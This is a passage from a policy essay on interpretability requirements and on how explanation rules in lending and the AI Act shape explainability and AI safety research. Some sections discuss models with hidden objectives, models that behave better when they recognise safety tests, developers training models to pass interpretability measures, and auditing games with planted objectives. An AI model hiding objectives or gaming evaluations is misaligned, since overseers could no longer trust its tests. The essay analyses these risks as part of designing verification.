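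Seth and Sankarapu call this the strongest objection to their proposal. They would have developers submit several kinds of evidence so that no single result is decisive. That makes manipulation harder, but a developer that can train a model to satisfy one measure can also train it to satisfy several. They have a better answer for cases where such evidence turns out to be unreliable, which is that governments should then ask developers to prove narrower claims rather than accept weaker proof.

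### Paying for research instead

A government could also support interpretability without requiring results. The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* recommends that the US government fund basic research through grants, prizes and tax credits. It also recommends that federal agencies sign research agreements with AI companies and interpretability groups to find and try to repair weaknesses in systems meant for high-stakes uses.

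Public funding for interpretability research avoids the worst incentives of a mandate, because a researcher with a grant can report that a method failed, while a developer waiting to release a model would be worse off for doing so. But funding research doesn't tell a regulator whether a particular model is safe. Governments could combine the two approaches by first funding the methods and later adopting a rule that relies on them.

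The memo's third recommendation, which is less cautious, is that agencies buying AI for high-stakes uses should prefer more interpretable systems, partly by counting a lack of understanding against a system. Agencies would need a way to rank systems by interpretability, but the memo says this is currently difficult and standard metrics may be premature. Until such metrics exist, a supplier could gain an advantage with an impressive but untested explanation, much as it could under a mandate.

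### What a workable requirement would specify

Seth and Sankarapu have designed a voluntary pilot that shows how detailed a requirement would have to be. The developer makes a claim about how its model reliably behaves in a given context, for example that it refuses to give detailed help with making a biological weapon. It then supplies three kinds of evidence:

- a probe that recognises the relevant requests from the model's activations;
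- an experiment showing that refusals become less frequent when researchers disable certain components;
- a comparison showing that the probe's pattern, or the circuit, emerged during safety training.

An independent body sets minimum scores in advance, including 0.95 for the probe. A verifier reruns the analyses on secure hardware with a fixed computing budget, and publishes the result even if the developer fails.

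These rules would make it hard to hide a bad result, but they leave out the most difficult claims. A verifier can observe whether a model refuses a request but not whether it lacks a hidden objective, and the pilot excludes claims that the verifier cannot test on examples. The simpler analyses are feasible for models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, but the full set is still infeasible for the largest models. The verifier also follows the developer's code, which can confirm the numbers but not the developer's interpretation of them.

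A requirement aimed at deception would need a narrower claim than "this model is not deceptive". A developer might claim that recognising safety tests does not make its model behave better in them. An evaluator can test that by suppressing the recognition and comparing the results. The rule need not prescribe a method, since techniques will change, but the developer should commit to one before seeing the results, so that it cannot try several and report only the most favourable result.

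Auditing games could supply an error rate for claims about hidden objectives. Suppose an independent body prepares 20 models with planted objectives and 20 without. The developer's team, which does not know which are which, detects 18 of the planted objectives and wrongly flags two of the other models. If an evaluator initially thought a new model had a 10% chance of having a hidden objective, finding none with this method would lower that estimate to about 1.2%. A behavioural test that every model passes would leave it at 10%.

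The 1.2% is uncertain because the detection rate comes from only 20 planted objectives. The true rate could be below 70%, in which case the remaining chance would be about 4%. An objective that arose during ordinary training might also be harder to find than one researchers planted.

Outside evaluators should therefore choose the test models and keep the answers secret. They should also be able to run their own analyses on the model awaiting release, with the kind of access that Casper and colleagues describe, and should not depend on the developer for their next contract. Casper and colleagues point to financial auditing, where US law requires auditors to avoid conflicts of interest.

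## How compliance demand shapes explainability research

Developers of frontier models do not yet have to supply interpretability evidence, but American lenders have for decades had to give reasons when they refuse credit. If rules influence what researchers study, the effect should appear first in work on explaining individual decisions. The evidence for this effect is strong inside one large bank and weaker elsewhere.

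### How a rule could reach researchers

Each route by which a rule on explanations could influence research would leave different traces.

| Route | What one would see if the rule mattered | What could look the same without it |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring and budgets | Regulated firms hire explainability specialists after a rule changes, while other firms do not | Firms hire them because they have started using complex models |
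| Tool vendors | Vendors add features that match a rule's wording, such as a ranked list of reasons | Customers want the same features for finding faults |
| Grants | A funder's call names a law, and applicants change topic to fit it | Applicants relabel work they had already planned |
| Competitions and datasets | Researchers adopt a regulated industry's tasks and data | Researchers use the data because it is free |
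| Stated reasons | Papers cite a law and design their methods to meet its terms | Authors cite the law to show that their work matters |

Job advertisements and budgets from before and after a rule would be the best evidence for the first route, but companies rarely publish their budgets. Most of the available evidence concerns the other routes or comes from researchers at regulated firms.

### Counterfactual explanations after 2017

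The best-known possible example of law influencing explainability research is *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, the law-review article on the GDPR that proposed counterfactual explanations. According to *Endogenous Macrodynamics in Algorithmic Recourse* (2023), its method became the baseline for many later methods. By 2021 there were at least 100 counterfactual methods, which Keane, Kenny and colleagues surveyed in *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations* (2021). Two reviews from 2020 had covered 52 between them.

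Keane and colleagues give three reasons for this growth. First, LIME and SHAP had shown that software could explain predictions automatically, and Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell turned the search for a counterfactual into an optimisation problem, which computer scientists know how to work on. Second, psychologists and philosophers had long argued that people think about causes by imagining alternatives, and Tim Miller's influential review brought that argument to AI researchers. The third reason, which Keane and colleagues call the "final fillip", was the claim that counterfactuals complied with the GDPR.

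The timing doesn't separate these causes. *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) found that most papers on the subject dated from 2019 onwards, soon after both the GDPR took effect and SHAP appeared. It also mapped authors' keywords and concluded that medical decision-making seemed to motivate the recent work. Keane and colleagues identify forerunners of the idea from 2009 and 2014, before the GDPR.

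This research also began before the law had settled whether people had a right to an explanation. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell saw no binding right to one in the GDPR, but wanted companies to offer counterfactuals anyway, for both favourable and unfavourable decisions, and whether or not a human had taken part. The CJEU did not recognise a right to an explanation until 2025, when researchers had already been publishing these methods for years. They were responding to an argument about what the law should achieve, and perhaps to an expectation of stricter rules.

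The legal argument probably influenced the kind of problem researchers worked on more than the number of researchers. It starts with one person, one decision and a company that wants to keep its model secret. Later work mostly kept that starting point and refined the answer. Verma, Dickerson and Hines (2020), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning*, reviewed 39 papers and found researchers adding requirements to Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell's original formula. Explanations should change few features, avoid changes a person cannot make, such as becoming younger, and recommend only realistic combinations. Researchers can meet these requirements without understanding the model's internals. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell thought that understanding how algorithms work was "of great importance and should be pursued", but their method explains individual decisions without it.

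Keane and colleagues found few tests of whether people understood the explanations. They report in one place that researchers had tested 21% of the methods on users, and in another that 25 of the 100 papers proposing methods included such a test. Only seven compared one method with another. Keane and colleagues also point out that the claim that counterfactuals comply with the GDPR assumes that people find them comprehensible, which nobody had sufficiently shown. If companies' need to comply had driven the research closely, one would expect many tests of comprehension, because an explanation people cannot understand is little use under the GDPR. A new distance measure is easier to publish than an experiment with refused borrowers, and academic incentives seem to have decided which got done.

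### The FICO challenge of 2018

For the competition that Rudin's team entered, FICO released real applications for home-equity credit lines, which are loans secured on the borrower's house. The company asked researchers to predict who would repay and to explain both the whole model and its individual predictions. The dataset had 10,459 entries, according to *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (2021).

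A team from IBM won first place in one evaluation with two rules, each with three conditions. *AI Explainability 360* (2021) reports that these rules were right about 72% of the time, compared with about 74% for the best model of any kind. The judges gave data scientists the explanations without the model's predictions and asked them to predict the model's output. This is a sensible test of whether an explanation shows how a model behaves, although the data scientists knew far more about lending models than most applicants do.

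The challenge brought some of the lending industry's requirements into research. FICO required that predicted risk only rise or only fall as certain features increased, so that a better record could never count against an applicant. *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018) describes a model built to respect this constraint, which standard methods such as decision trees could not easily do. The model is also readable, although the paper notes that FICO asked only for explanations and suggests that the company might prefer to keep a "secret sauce". FICO's commercial interests therefore influenced the challenge's requirements without fully determining what entrants built.

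Other researchers kept using the data after the competition ended. *Efficient Search for Diverse Coherent Explanations* (2019) and *Learning Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Tabular Data* (2019) both tried new counterfactual methods on it. The first paper criticised one of FICO's tasks, in which data scientists used explanations to help predict test cases, because an opaque but accurate model could have done well at it. A method that works on 23 prepared features from a credit file may not work on other data, so a free dataset can steer research towards lending problems even when the researchers have no interest in lending law.

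The legal link is plausible but indirect. The law requires lenders that buy FICO's scores to give reasons for refusals, so FICO has a motive to want explanations. It would also want them to help sell machine-learning products to cautious banks. IBM's winning entry used an algorithm that its researchers had published separately, so the challenge encouraged them to apply their method more than to invent it.

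### Research inside a bank

The link between rules and research is much easier to trace at Wells Fargo. Sudjianto and Zhang worked in the bank's corporate model-risk department when they wrote *Designing Inherently Interpretable Machine Learning Models* (2021). They cited SR 11-7, the guidance on model risk then in force, and a new handbook in which the OCC told examiners to assess whether banks' ratings of AI models took explainability into account. They argued that a black box with a post-hoc explanation could be harder to defend to regulators than a readable model. They also wrote that it was difficult to check whether neural networks were conceptually sound, and that this was a major obstacle to using them for credit risk.

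Their department had been working on this obstacle. Yang, Zhang and Sudjianto (2020), in *GAMI-Net*, designed a neural network with the University of Hong Kong whose output is a sum of simple parts:

prediction = μ + Σ hⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ)

Here μ is a starting value, each h is the effect of one feature, and each f is the joint effect of two. A small separate network learns each effect. Training fits the single-feature effects first, then fits the joint effects to the remaining error. A validator can plot the effect of income as a curve and the joint effect of income and debt as a coloured grid, and check whether each makes business sense.

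The department's other approach, a toolkit called Aletheia, examines the internals of ordinary neural networks built from ReLU units, which either pass on a weighted sum or output zero. For any given borrower, a fixed set of units is active, and the network reduces to one weighted sum with exact coefficients, like a scorecard's. Sudjianto and Zhang demonstrated this on 16,000 mortgage loan records. Banking guidance thus contributed to research on model internals, at least in this case. But their network had two layers of five units, which allow at most 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations of active units. The number of combinations becomes unmanageable in much larger networks, and language models also contain other kinds of computation.

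The bank's researchers then helped turn their methods into free software. In *PiML Toolbox for Interpretable Machine Learning Model Development and Diagnostics*, Sudjianto, Zhang and colleagues (2023) describe their toolbox as "particularly needed for model risk management in banking". They say several financial institutions have adopted it since its launch in May 2022, and they thank model-risk staff at various institutions for feedback. PiML includes GAMI-Net and other readable models, along with LIME and SHAP. It also has tests that look for groups of cases where a model does badly, or measure how much its accuracy falls when the data changes. These tests work without access to the model's internals. If a bank imports a model it has already trained, PiML treats it as a black box even if it is readable.

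Wells Fargo is the strongest of these cases because the researchers worked for the department that had to satisfy supervisors, cited the guidance, and built tools for the checks it describes. Still, similar research developed without bank supervisors. *InterpretML* (2019) presents a Microsoft toolkit built around the explainable boosting machine, another model that adds up the effects of single features and pairs of features. The paper mentions regulatory compliance as one use, alongside finding faults in models and helping people work with computers. Without SR 11-7, Wells Fargo might have had fewer people working on readable models, but somebody would probably have developed such models anyway.

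### Vendors and funders

Credit bureaus have also responded directly to law. US law requires them to list the main factors that lowered a person's score. Mohammadi, Malik and colleagues (2022), in *Regulating eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) May Harm Consumers*, report that this requirement pushed Experian and Equifax to develop AI models that produce clearer reasons. Such work may add little to public knowledge. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (2021) notes that many companies now sell explanation technology to lenders, but that Equifax's method and model are proprietary.

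Vendors also publish research. The three researchers who wrote the 2020 review of counterfactuals all listed an affiliation with Arthur AI, which sells software for monitoring models. They wrote that links with established legal doctrine made counterfactuals appealing for systems in finance and healthcare. That is a sales argument as well as a scientific one, though the review is a useful technical guide. Market forecasts are less helpful. Mohammadi and colleagues cite a consultancy's estimate that the explainable AI market was worth $4.4 billion in 2021 and would reach $21 billion by 2030, but a total like this does not separate compliance spending from what companies would have spent anyway.

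The clearest evidence of a legal effect on grants would be a call for proposals that named a law, followed by a change in what applicants studied. Acknowledgements in papers are weaker evidence, but they do show that explainability research is funded by organisations with quite different aims. A grant from a British research council, through the Alan Turing Institute, supported Wachter and her co-authors. The funders of *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* include a philanthropic programme for technical AI safety, the US National Science Foundation and a federal health programme on safe and explainable AI. The US defence department, which has its own reasons for wanting pilots and analysts to understand AI, has also funded explainability research.

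### Papers that cite the AI Act

*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* also mentions a law that has little to do with the paper. In a short passage on policy, it states that the AI Act "mandates explainability for high-risk AI systems", citing a web page on Article 86. That article concerns explanations to affected people, and a loan officer's written reasons may satisfy it. Article 13, on outputs that deployers can interpret, would have been a better citation, but neither article requires the kind of research that much of the paper discusses, such as finding the components of a model responsible for a behaviour.

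*Transparent AI* (2025), a white paper by Ramachandram, Joshi and colleagues at the Vector Institute in Toronto, similarly says that the Act "explicitly requires transparency and explainability" for high-risk uses, and that providers must make their systems interpretable by users and affected parties. This conflates the provider's duty to the deployer with the deployer's duty to the affected person. The paper also calls the Act "proposed" a year after it entered into force. Its observation that most rules do not specify how to evaluate an explanation is better supported.

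Such errors matter little to the papers' main arguments, which do not depend on the Act. For the same reason, the citations are weak evidence that the Act caused the research. Researchers write introductions partly to persuade reviewers and funders that a subject is important, often after they have done the work. Citing a law is a convenient way to do this, and when a paper gives several motives, readers may not be able to tell which one mattered.

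Counting citations of laws would also miss real influence. The abstract of *GAMI-Net* gives the difficulty of interpreting neural networks as its motive and doesn't mention regulation, although two of its authors worked in a department that managed model risk under supervisory guidance. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* cites two European laws, but charities, science agencies and companies funded it. Sorting papers by the motives in their opening paragraphs could easily misclassify both.

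### How many papers, and how many tests on people

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) carried out the largest count of this literature in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. They searched titles and abstracts in Scopus, a database of academic publications, for "XAI", or for words beginning with "explainab", "interpretab", "understandab" or "transparen" next to a term such as "AI" or "machine learning". They excluded reviews, workshop papers and non-English papers, which left 18,254 papers.

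They then looked for papers in which "human", "user" or a similar word came just before a word such as "experiment", "test", "evaluation" or "interview", and read the 253 they found. Sixteen were off topic, 109 had not tested their explanations on people, and 128 had. The 128 are 0.7% of the original total.

The real share is almost certainly higher. The second search did not include the word "study", so it would have missed an abstract that described a "user study" and used none of the other phrases. It would also have missed any paper that mentioned its experiment only in the main text. Suh and colleagues reply that even if they had missed nine out of ten papers with user tests, the share would be only 7%. But they also cite a survey of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, which found that about one in five had evaluated explanations with users, and Keane and colleagues' figures for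 counterfactuals are similar. It is safer to say that most papers on explainability include no test on people than to say that fewer than 1% include one.

Many of the tests were also poor. Thirteen of the 128 papers didn't say how many people took part, some relied on two or three experts, and many recruited students to stand in for doctors or pilots. Some just asked participants whether an explanation was explainable. A bank that wanted to know whether refused applicants could understand its letters would learn little from such tests.

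Suh and colleagues did not record why researchers did the work, so their total cannot show how much of it was done in response to law. The total is also a poor measure of the field's balance, because the search would miss a paper on "mechanistic interpretability" unless its title or abstract also contained one of the required phrases.

### What economics can add

Economists have long studied how rules redirect innovation, especially in environmental policy. A tax on emissions gives companies a reason to develop cleaner technology by making it more profitable, and economists can use patents to get a rough count of inventions before and after the tax. Estimating what would have happened without the rule is harder. Suppose researchers at banks published 20 papers on explaining models in the year before a new rule and 50 in the year after. If researchers at retailers, which the rule did not cover,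 went from 20 to 40 over the same period, the rule might account for only 10 of the banks' 30 extra papers.

Mohammadi and colleagues study a different question, namely whether requiring explanations benefits consumers. In their model, two firms sell an AI-based product such as a loan. A customer's benefit from buying is

u = V + θq − p − t(1 − ξ)|x − e|

where V is the value of having the product at all, q is its quality, θ is how much the customer cares about quality, and p is the price. The last term is the cost of an unsatisfactory explanation. The distance |x − e| measures how badly the firm's method suits the customer, t is how much that matters, and ξ is the level of explanation, from 0 for none to 1 for full. With t = 10 and a distance of 0.3, a customer loses 3 units of benefit if there is no explanation, 0.6 if ξ is 0.8, and nothing if ξ is 1.

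In the model, each firm decides whether to offer explanations (if the regulator leaves it a choice), then sets its quality and finally its price. Higher quality costs more, but explanations are free because open-source tools exist. The model also assumes that explaining a decision does not make the AI less accurate or reveal trade secrets.

Mohammadi and colleagues find that a regulator should not always require full explanations. When customers choose between two firms mainly by their explanations, fuller ones make the products more alike, and the firms compete by cutting prices. Prices can fall so far that neither firm can cover the cost of quality. Both then leave the market, and customers lose the product. If customers choose mainly by quality, both firms will offer explanations even when the rule is optional, so a compulsory rule adds nothing. Overall, a compulsory rule at a well-chosen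 level does at least as well as an optional one.

Part of the case against full explanations is also weaker than it looks. When both firms use the same explanation method, the objection to a high level of explanation is that the model has no stable outcome. The model therefore makes no prediction in that case, so it doesn't show that customers would be harmed. It also assumes that more explanation is always better for the customer, which leaves out explanations that are detailed but wrong.

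The assumption that matters most for the direction of research is that explanations are free. Companies in the model never hire specialists, buy software or sponsor a university, so it excludes the spending through which compliance demand would influence research. The model does suggest, however, that firms will supply some explanations without a rule if customers value them, so only spending beyond what firms would have done anyway is due to the law.

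In April 2026 American supervisors narrowed their model-risk guidance mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. To measure how much extra explainability work the guidance had prompted, an economist could compare job advertisements and publications from banks just above and just below that threshold, before and after the change. If supervisors' expectations had been driving the work, it should decline at the smaller banks relative to the larger ones. If it continues at the same rate in both groups, the banks probably wanted it for their own reasons.

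## Whether compliance demand draws effort from safety research

Even if a comparison of large and small banks showed that supervisors' guidance had prompted extra explainability work, safety research might have lost nothing by it. The claim that it does lose depends on three premises:

1. Rules on explanations lead people to do research that they would not otherwise have done.
2. Some of those people, or the money that pays them, would otherwise have gone to safety-oriented interpretability.
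3. Their research produces little that safety researchers can use.

### A simple accounting

In an invented example, rules on explanations create 1,000 person-years of work in a year, and 5% of that effort would otherwise have gone to safety-oriented interpretability, so safety research loses 50 person-years. If the compliance work also yields methods and findings that save safety researchers 20 person-years, the net loss is 30 person-years.

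In general,

net effect = N × (t − d)

where N is the amount of compliance work, d is the share of it that would have gone to safety research, and t is the value of its results to safety research, as a share of N. With these figures the net effect is 1,000 × (0.02 − 0.05), or −30.

| What changes | Person-years lost | Person-years gained | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 | 20 | −30 |
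| Only 1% of the work would have gone to safety research | 10 | 20 | +10 |
| 20% would have gone there | 200 | 20 | −180 |
| The results save safety researchers 60 person-years | 50 | 60 | +10 |
| People trained in compliance jobs later do 40 person-years of safety research | 50 | 60 | +10 |

The loss disappears if the diverted share falls to 2% or the results are worth 50 person-years. N changes the size of the effect but not its sign, so forecasts of the size of the explainable AI market can't settle whether there is a loss.

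The 5% is an average that may combine very different groups. Perhaps 900 of the 1,000 person-years go to staff who run existing tools and write refusal notices, none of whom would have studied frontier models. The other 100 go to research. If 20% of that research effort would otherwise have gone to safety, the loss is only 20 person-years, which equals the gain.

Losing 50 person-years would still matter to a small field. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that the equivalent of about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2025, up from 300 in 2022, and only some of them study model internals. Compliance work may still have drawn people away during this period, because the field might otherwise have grown faster.

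### Do rules set the research agenda?

Wells Fargo's model-risk department developed new methods partly to satisfy supervisors, but there is little evidence that rules have the same effect on university researchers. Nannini, Balayn and Smith (2023), in *Explainability in AI Policies*, compared policy documents from the EU, the US and the UK with the research literature. They noticed that most researchers were working on explanations for deep learning, while many organisations still relied on older kinds of machine learning. They suspected that this mismatch came from how the research community distributes publications, recognition and other rewards.

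If companies' legal needs had determined what researchers studied, researchers would presumably have concentrated on the models those companies used. They generally seem not to have, though this impression isn't based on a count of papers. It fits the shortage of user tests for counterfactual explanations, which also seemed to reflect academic incentives.

This could change, because the legal demand is now clearer. Since the review appeared, the EU has adopted the AI Act and the CJEU has recognised a right to an explanation. Nannini and colleagues also urge researchers to prioritise needs that arise from policy documents. If more researchers follow that advice, the argument that compliance work diverts effort from safety research will become more plausible.

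### The complaint that research serves justification

Biecek and Samek (2024), in *Position*, come closest to saying that researchers favor the wrong kind of explainability research. They divide the field into two cultures. "BLUE" research produces simple explanations that help a bank customer or patient accept or challenge a decision. "RED" research helps developers and auditors find faults in a model, so its explanations can be complicated but must be faithful. They argue that researchers have neglected RED work and that AI safety depends on it.

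Part of their evidence is that reviewers often expect a new method to come with a study of ordinary users, which makes it harder to publish a technique that only experts would use. They also looked at highly cited reviews of the field from the previous year and found that most focused on trust, fairness and ease of understanding, while few discussed finding and fixing errors in models.

Suh and colleagues found that most explainability papers include no test on people, which is hard to reconcile with the complaint about reviewers. Reviewers can't have been enforcing an expectation of such tests very strictly, although a count of published papers would miss those that reviewers had rejected. Reviews of published papers are also an imperfect guide to how researchers spend their time. Biecek and Samek themselves suggest that companies may keep their best fault-finding methods secret, which would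 make RED work look rarer than it is.

They also don't blame the law in particular, since legal issues are only one of four motives they list for BLUE research, along with responsibility, trust and ethics. Their RED category is also much wider than safety-oriented interpretability. It includes research on how language models store facts, but also comparisons of several equally accurate models trained on the same hospital data. A shift from BLUE to RED might therefore lead to better-tested medical models without adding any research on deception in frontier models.

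### Officials who think the problem is covered

Safety research could also lose support without anyone changing jobs. Suppose a science agency has funded a programme on explaining medical AI to patients. It might then reject a proposal to study the internals of language models because its "explainability" budget is spent, even though the two projects address different problems.

This confusion is possible. Nannini and colleagues found that policy documents often mention explainability without specifying who needs the explanation or why, but they did not document any grants lost as a result. They also found that EU policy said more about explanations for oversight than about explanations for end users, which suggests that officials were not thinking only of refused applicants.

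Some writers on compliance ask for both kinds of work. *Opacity as a Feature, Not a Flaw* (2025) borrows the RED and BLUE categories and links RED explanations to Article 9 of the AI Act, on risk management, and BLUE ones to Article 13, on transparency. Both articles require less than this reading suggests, but a compliance officer who accepted it would have a reason to pay for scrutiny of the model as well as for better letters.

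### Separate communities and separate money

The best evidence against the idea that compliance demand draws effort from safety research is that many safety researchers came from elsewhere. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) describes two groups that study the internals of language models. The older group is part of academic research on natural language processing (NLP). It held its first dedicated workshop in 2018, and by 2020 one of the main NLP conferences had a track for its papers.

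The other group grew up around Chris Olah, who coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" while working on image models and turned to language models in 2021. Many of its members came from outside NLP or even outside machine learning, drawn by arguments that language models might threaten humanity's survival and that understanding them better could reduce the danger. Until mid-2023 they mostly shared results on blogs, forums and chat servers. The MATS training program became an important way for newcomers to join, and charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its donations, gave millions in grants.

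People who entered the field this way were unlikely to have worked on refusal notices otherwise, and the charities had no such notices to write. The share of this group's effort that was diverted is probably close to zero.

There is less evidence about academics. Both groups in this history study model internals, so they don't divide into compliance and safety researchers. A doctoral student in machine learning might well work on either compliance or safety, depending on which grant the supervisor has won. But Saphra and Wiegreffe describe a pull towards safety. They write that NLP researchers increasingly call their own work "mechanistic" because students want to do mechanistic work and funders will pay for it. Both come from the NLP side and write with some irritation. Any account of how compliance money redirects academics should also consider the effect of safety money.

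The two groups have since grown closer. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) reports that their quarrels led to a productive exchange of methods. Closer contact should help good ideas spread, but it also means more people could take either kind of job, so the old separation may protect safety research less in future.

Inside the AI companies, interpretability research probably loses more staff and funding to the development of new models than to legal compliance. Amodei writes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind do some interpretability work, as Anthropic does. These teams study their own companies' models for the companies' own reasons. He complains that interpretability gets less attention than the constant stream of new models.

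For now, the timing of the rules also limits how much effort compliance draws from safety research. American bank supervisors left generative AI out of their model-risk guidance, and the EU has postponed its requirements for high-risk systems until at least December 2027. Most compliance work therefore concerns models such as gradient-boosted trees, and a specialist in those would need considerable retraining to study a language model. The same timing reduces the potential benefit to safety research, since the law gives companies little reason to pay for research on language models.

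### What safety researchers can reuse

Kästner and Crook give the best theoretical reason to expect little from compliance work. They say that explainability researchers mostly follow a "divide-and-conquer" strategy, in which they develop many methods, identify the situations in which people need explanations, and match methods to situations. For example, a borrower who is refused a loan gets a counterfactual, and a validator gets a feature ranking. Each explanation may be exactly right for its purpose, but nobody has found out how the model works as a whole.

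Some researchers compare interpretability methods to laboratory instruments. An EEG measures electrical activity in the brain but reveals nothing about its structure, however many readings are taken. Safety researchers need to understand how a neural network is organised. To learn this about a network or a brain, researchers have to combine instruments in a planned investigation, form hypotheses about the parts, and test how the parts work together.

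If this is right, even a million accurate refusal notices would contribute almost nothing to safety research, though the methods used to produce them might help. Kästner and Crook expect explanation methods to serve as tools in a larger investigation, and discoveries about a model's organisation to lead to better explanation methods.

Gradient-based attribution is an example of a tool that moved from saliency research into mechanistic interpretability. Olah chose the word "mechanistic" to distinguish his work from saliency maps, many of which rely on gradients. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, mechanistic researchers have since readopted gradient-based attribution. They apply it to a model's internal components instead of its inputs.

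It saves them a great deal of computing. Activation patching copies in activations from another run one component at a time, so a model with 10,000 components needs 10,000 checks. The gradient gives an estimate for all of them at once:

estimated effect ≈ (new activation − old activation) × gradient

If a component's activation would rise by 1.5, and the gradient of the output with respect to that activation is 0.4, the estimated effect on the output is 1.5 × 0.4, or 0.6. The estimate can be badly wrong if the output does not change in proportion to the activation, so researchers use it to find promising components and then patch those to measure their actual effects.

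Compliance demand did little to produce this tool, though, since researchers were using gradients to explain image classifiers by 2014, several years before the GDPR applied. The example shows that work on explaining individual outputs can help safety research, but not that work prompted by law has done so.

Biecek and Samek call SHAP "purple" because both developers and users can benefit from it. They cite FICO's credit-scoring competition as a model for the benchmarks that RED research needs. But SHAP is poorly suited to the language models that safety researchers worry about most.

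Other compliance work seems to have very little to offer safety researchers. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (2026) tested whether language models could explain the predictions of credit-risk models. Without a supplied ranking of the important features, the language models' own rankings generally agreed poorly with reference rankings such as SHAP's. The researchers concluded that a language model should put an existing ranking into words, not produce one. A bank could use that advice, but it doesn't explain how the language model works.

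### Mechanistic methods in finance

Evidence that compliance demand spreads safety research methods to other fields is easier to find than evidence that it draws effort from safety research. Researchers in finance have begun to apply these methods to language models, and several give regulation as a reason.

In *Mechanistic interpretability of large language models* (2024), Golgoon, Filom and Kannan of the American lender Discover prompted GPT-2 Small, an early language model with 12 layers, to identify possible violations of fair-lending law. They then used activation patching to find which attention heads, the components that move information between words, mattered most for its answers. Three heads pushed strongly towards the expected answer and two pushed against it. They based the study on an earlier one that traced how GPT-2 Small identifies who receives a gift in a sentence about two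 people. No bank would rely on a model this weak to check for fair-lending violations, so the study does little more than demonstrate the method.

In *Beyond the Black Box* (2025), Tatsat and Shater, analysts at Barclays, applied similar methods to trading, sentiment analysis, bias and false statements by models. They believed they were the first to do this in finance, which suggests that even the few people in the area were not reading each other's work. They stress the methods' value for compliance but admit that financial companies have not widely adopted them.

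Their main tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a language model's activations as a combination of a few features, each of which ideally stands for one concept. Training it means minimising

L = ‖x − x′‖² + α‖h‖₁

where x is the original set of activations, x′ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of it, and h lists how strongly each feature is present. The first term penalises an inaccurate reconstruction and the second penalises using many features at once. A larger α gives a shorter list of features but a less accurate reconstruction.

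Sparse autoencoders are expensive to train for a large model, and financial researchers have avoided the cost by using ones that Google DeepMind released for its open Gemma models. *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM* (2025) relies on them throughout. Finance benefits from safety research in this way, but safety research benefits in return only if the financial researchers discover something new about the methods or the models.

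Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, may have done so. They work at the Bank of England, though the paper is a preliminary draft and does not represent the Bank's views. They wrote 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that were identical except for the applicant's name, which was associated with Black Americans in one and White Americans in the other. They gave the applications to Gemma 3, one of Google's open models, and found no racial difference in its approvals or its confidence.

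Inside the model, however, the average gap between its activations for the two groups grew from layer to layer, up to the second-to-last. The researchers then added this average gap to the activations for individual applications. At the most sensitive layers, this reversed nearly all the decisions when it pushed applications from one racial group towards the other, but the opposite push did very little. The direction that worked was different in another company's model.

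People who work on AI safety will recognise the pattern from the backdoored models. Training fewer than 6,000 parameters in a single layer was enough to bring out a consistent bias in the model. The researchers tried to trace the racial difference to particular features with sparse autoencoders and failed, which is useful to know for anyone hoping to find deception with the same tool.

The researchers added the gap at 5 to 40 times its average size, and a model pushed that far may behave in ways it never would in ordinary use. So the reversals show that the information can affect decisions, but they don't establish that it normally does.

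The Bank of England funded the work jointly with BlueDot Impact, an AI safety training organisation that contributed a grant for computing. Both got a result they wanted. No rule required the project, so it is better evidence that safety research and compliance work overlap than that compliance demand will fund research that serves both.

### Could the law make interpretability profitable?

Amodei thinks legal demand could help interpretability by giving companies a commercial reason to understand their models. He writes that opacity is "literally a legal blocker" to using AI models in mortgage assessments, because the law requires lenders to explain their decisions. He says Anthropic will try to use interpretability for commercial advantage in industries that highly value explanations, and he invites competitors who dislike this to invest more in interpretability themselves.

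He overstates the legal barrier. American law does not ban any type of model, and a lender can use a scorecard to make the decision or test how the language model responds to altered applications. Both are much cheaper than identifying computations inside a frontier model. A bank will normally buy the cheapest explanation its lawyers accept, so mechanistic interpretability has to offer something these methods cannot, such as evidence of hidden bias like Gemma 3's.

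Commercial success could also lead an AI company to move its own researchers away from safety. Suppose a developer moves 10 of its 50 interpretability researchers to a product that explains mortgage decisions. Safety work immediately loses 10 people, and it gains overall only if the product's revenue pays for more than 10 new safety researchers or if what the product team learns is worth that much to safety work. A company under pressure to release its next model might easily spend the money on something else.

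### Data that would settle the question

Most of this evidence concerns what could happen. To estimate what share of compliance work displaces safety research, someone has to find out what the people doing it would have worked on instead.

Grant competitions offer a good test because applicants who narrowly win funding for research on user-facing explanations should be similar to those who narrowly miss it. Suppose each group has 200 people, and over the next five years 10 of the winners and 20 of the losers publish on the internals of frontier models. That would suggest the grants diverted about 5% of their recipients, the figure in the first row of the accounting. With numbers this small, chance could explain much of the difference, so researchers would need to combine many competitions. Funders hold the scores of unsuccessful applicants but seldom release them.

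Career records could show whether compliance jobs draw people from safety research or train people for it. A researcher could follow everyone who published on explainability in the three years before a rule and note where they worked three years later. The EU postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems in July 2026. If those duties had been drawing people away from safety research, applications to safety programmes from European explainability researchers should have risen afterwards, relative to applications from their American counterparts. Companies had expected the delay for months, though, which would make any effect harder to detect.

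It would be easier to ask people directly. Banks could ask new explainability staff which other jobs they had seriously considered, and programmes such as MATS could ask people who turn down a place the same question. If hardly anyone at the banks had considered safety research, and hardly anyone turns down MATS for a bank, the share diverted from safety research must be small.

The value of the results is harder to estimate. Citations are a poor guide, because researchers often cite work they haven't used. It would be better to list the methods that developers use to evaluate frontier models, then find out who devised each one and who funded them. If a bank or a compliance programme funded the work, the safety researchers who now use the method could estimate how long they would have needed to develop it themselves.
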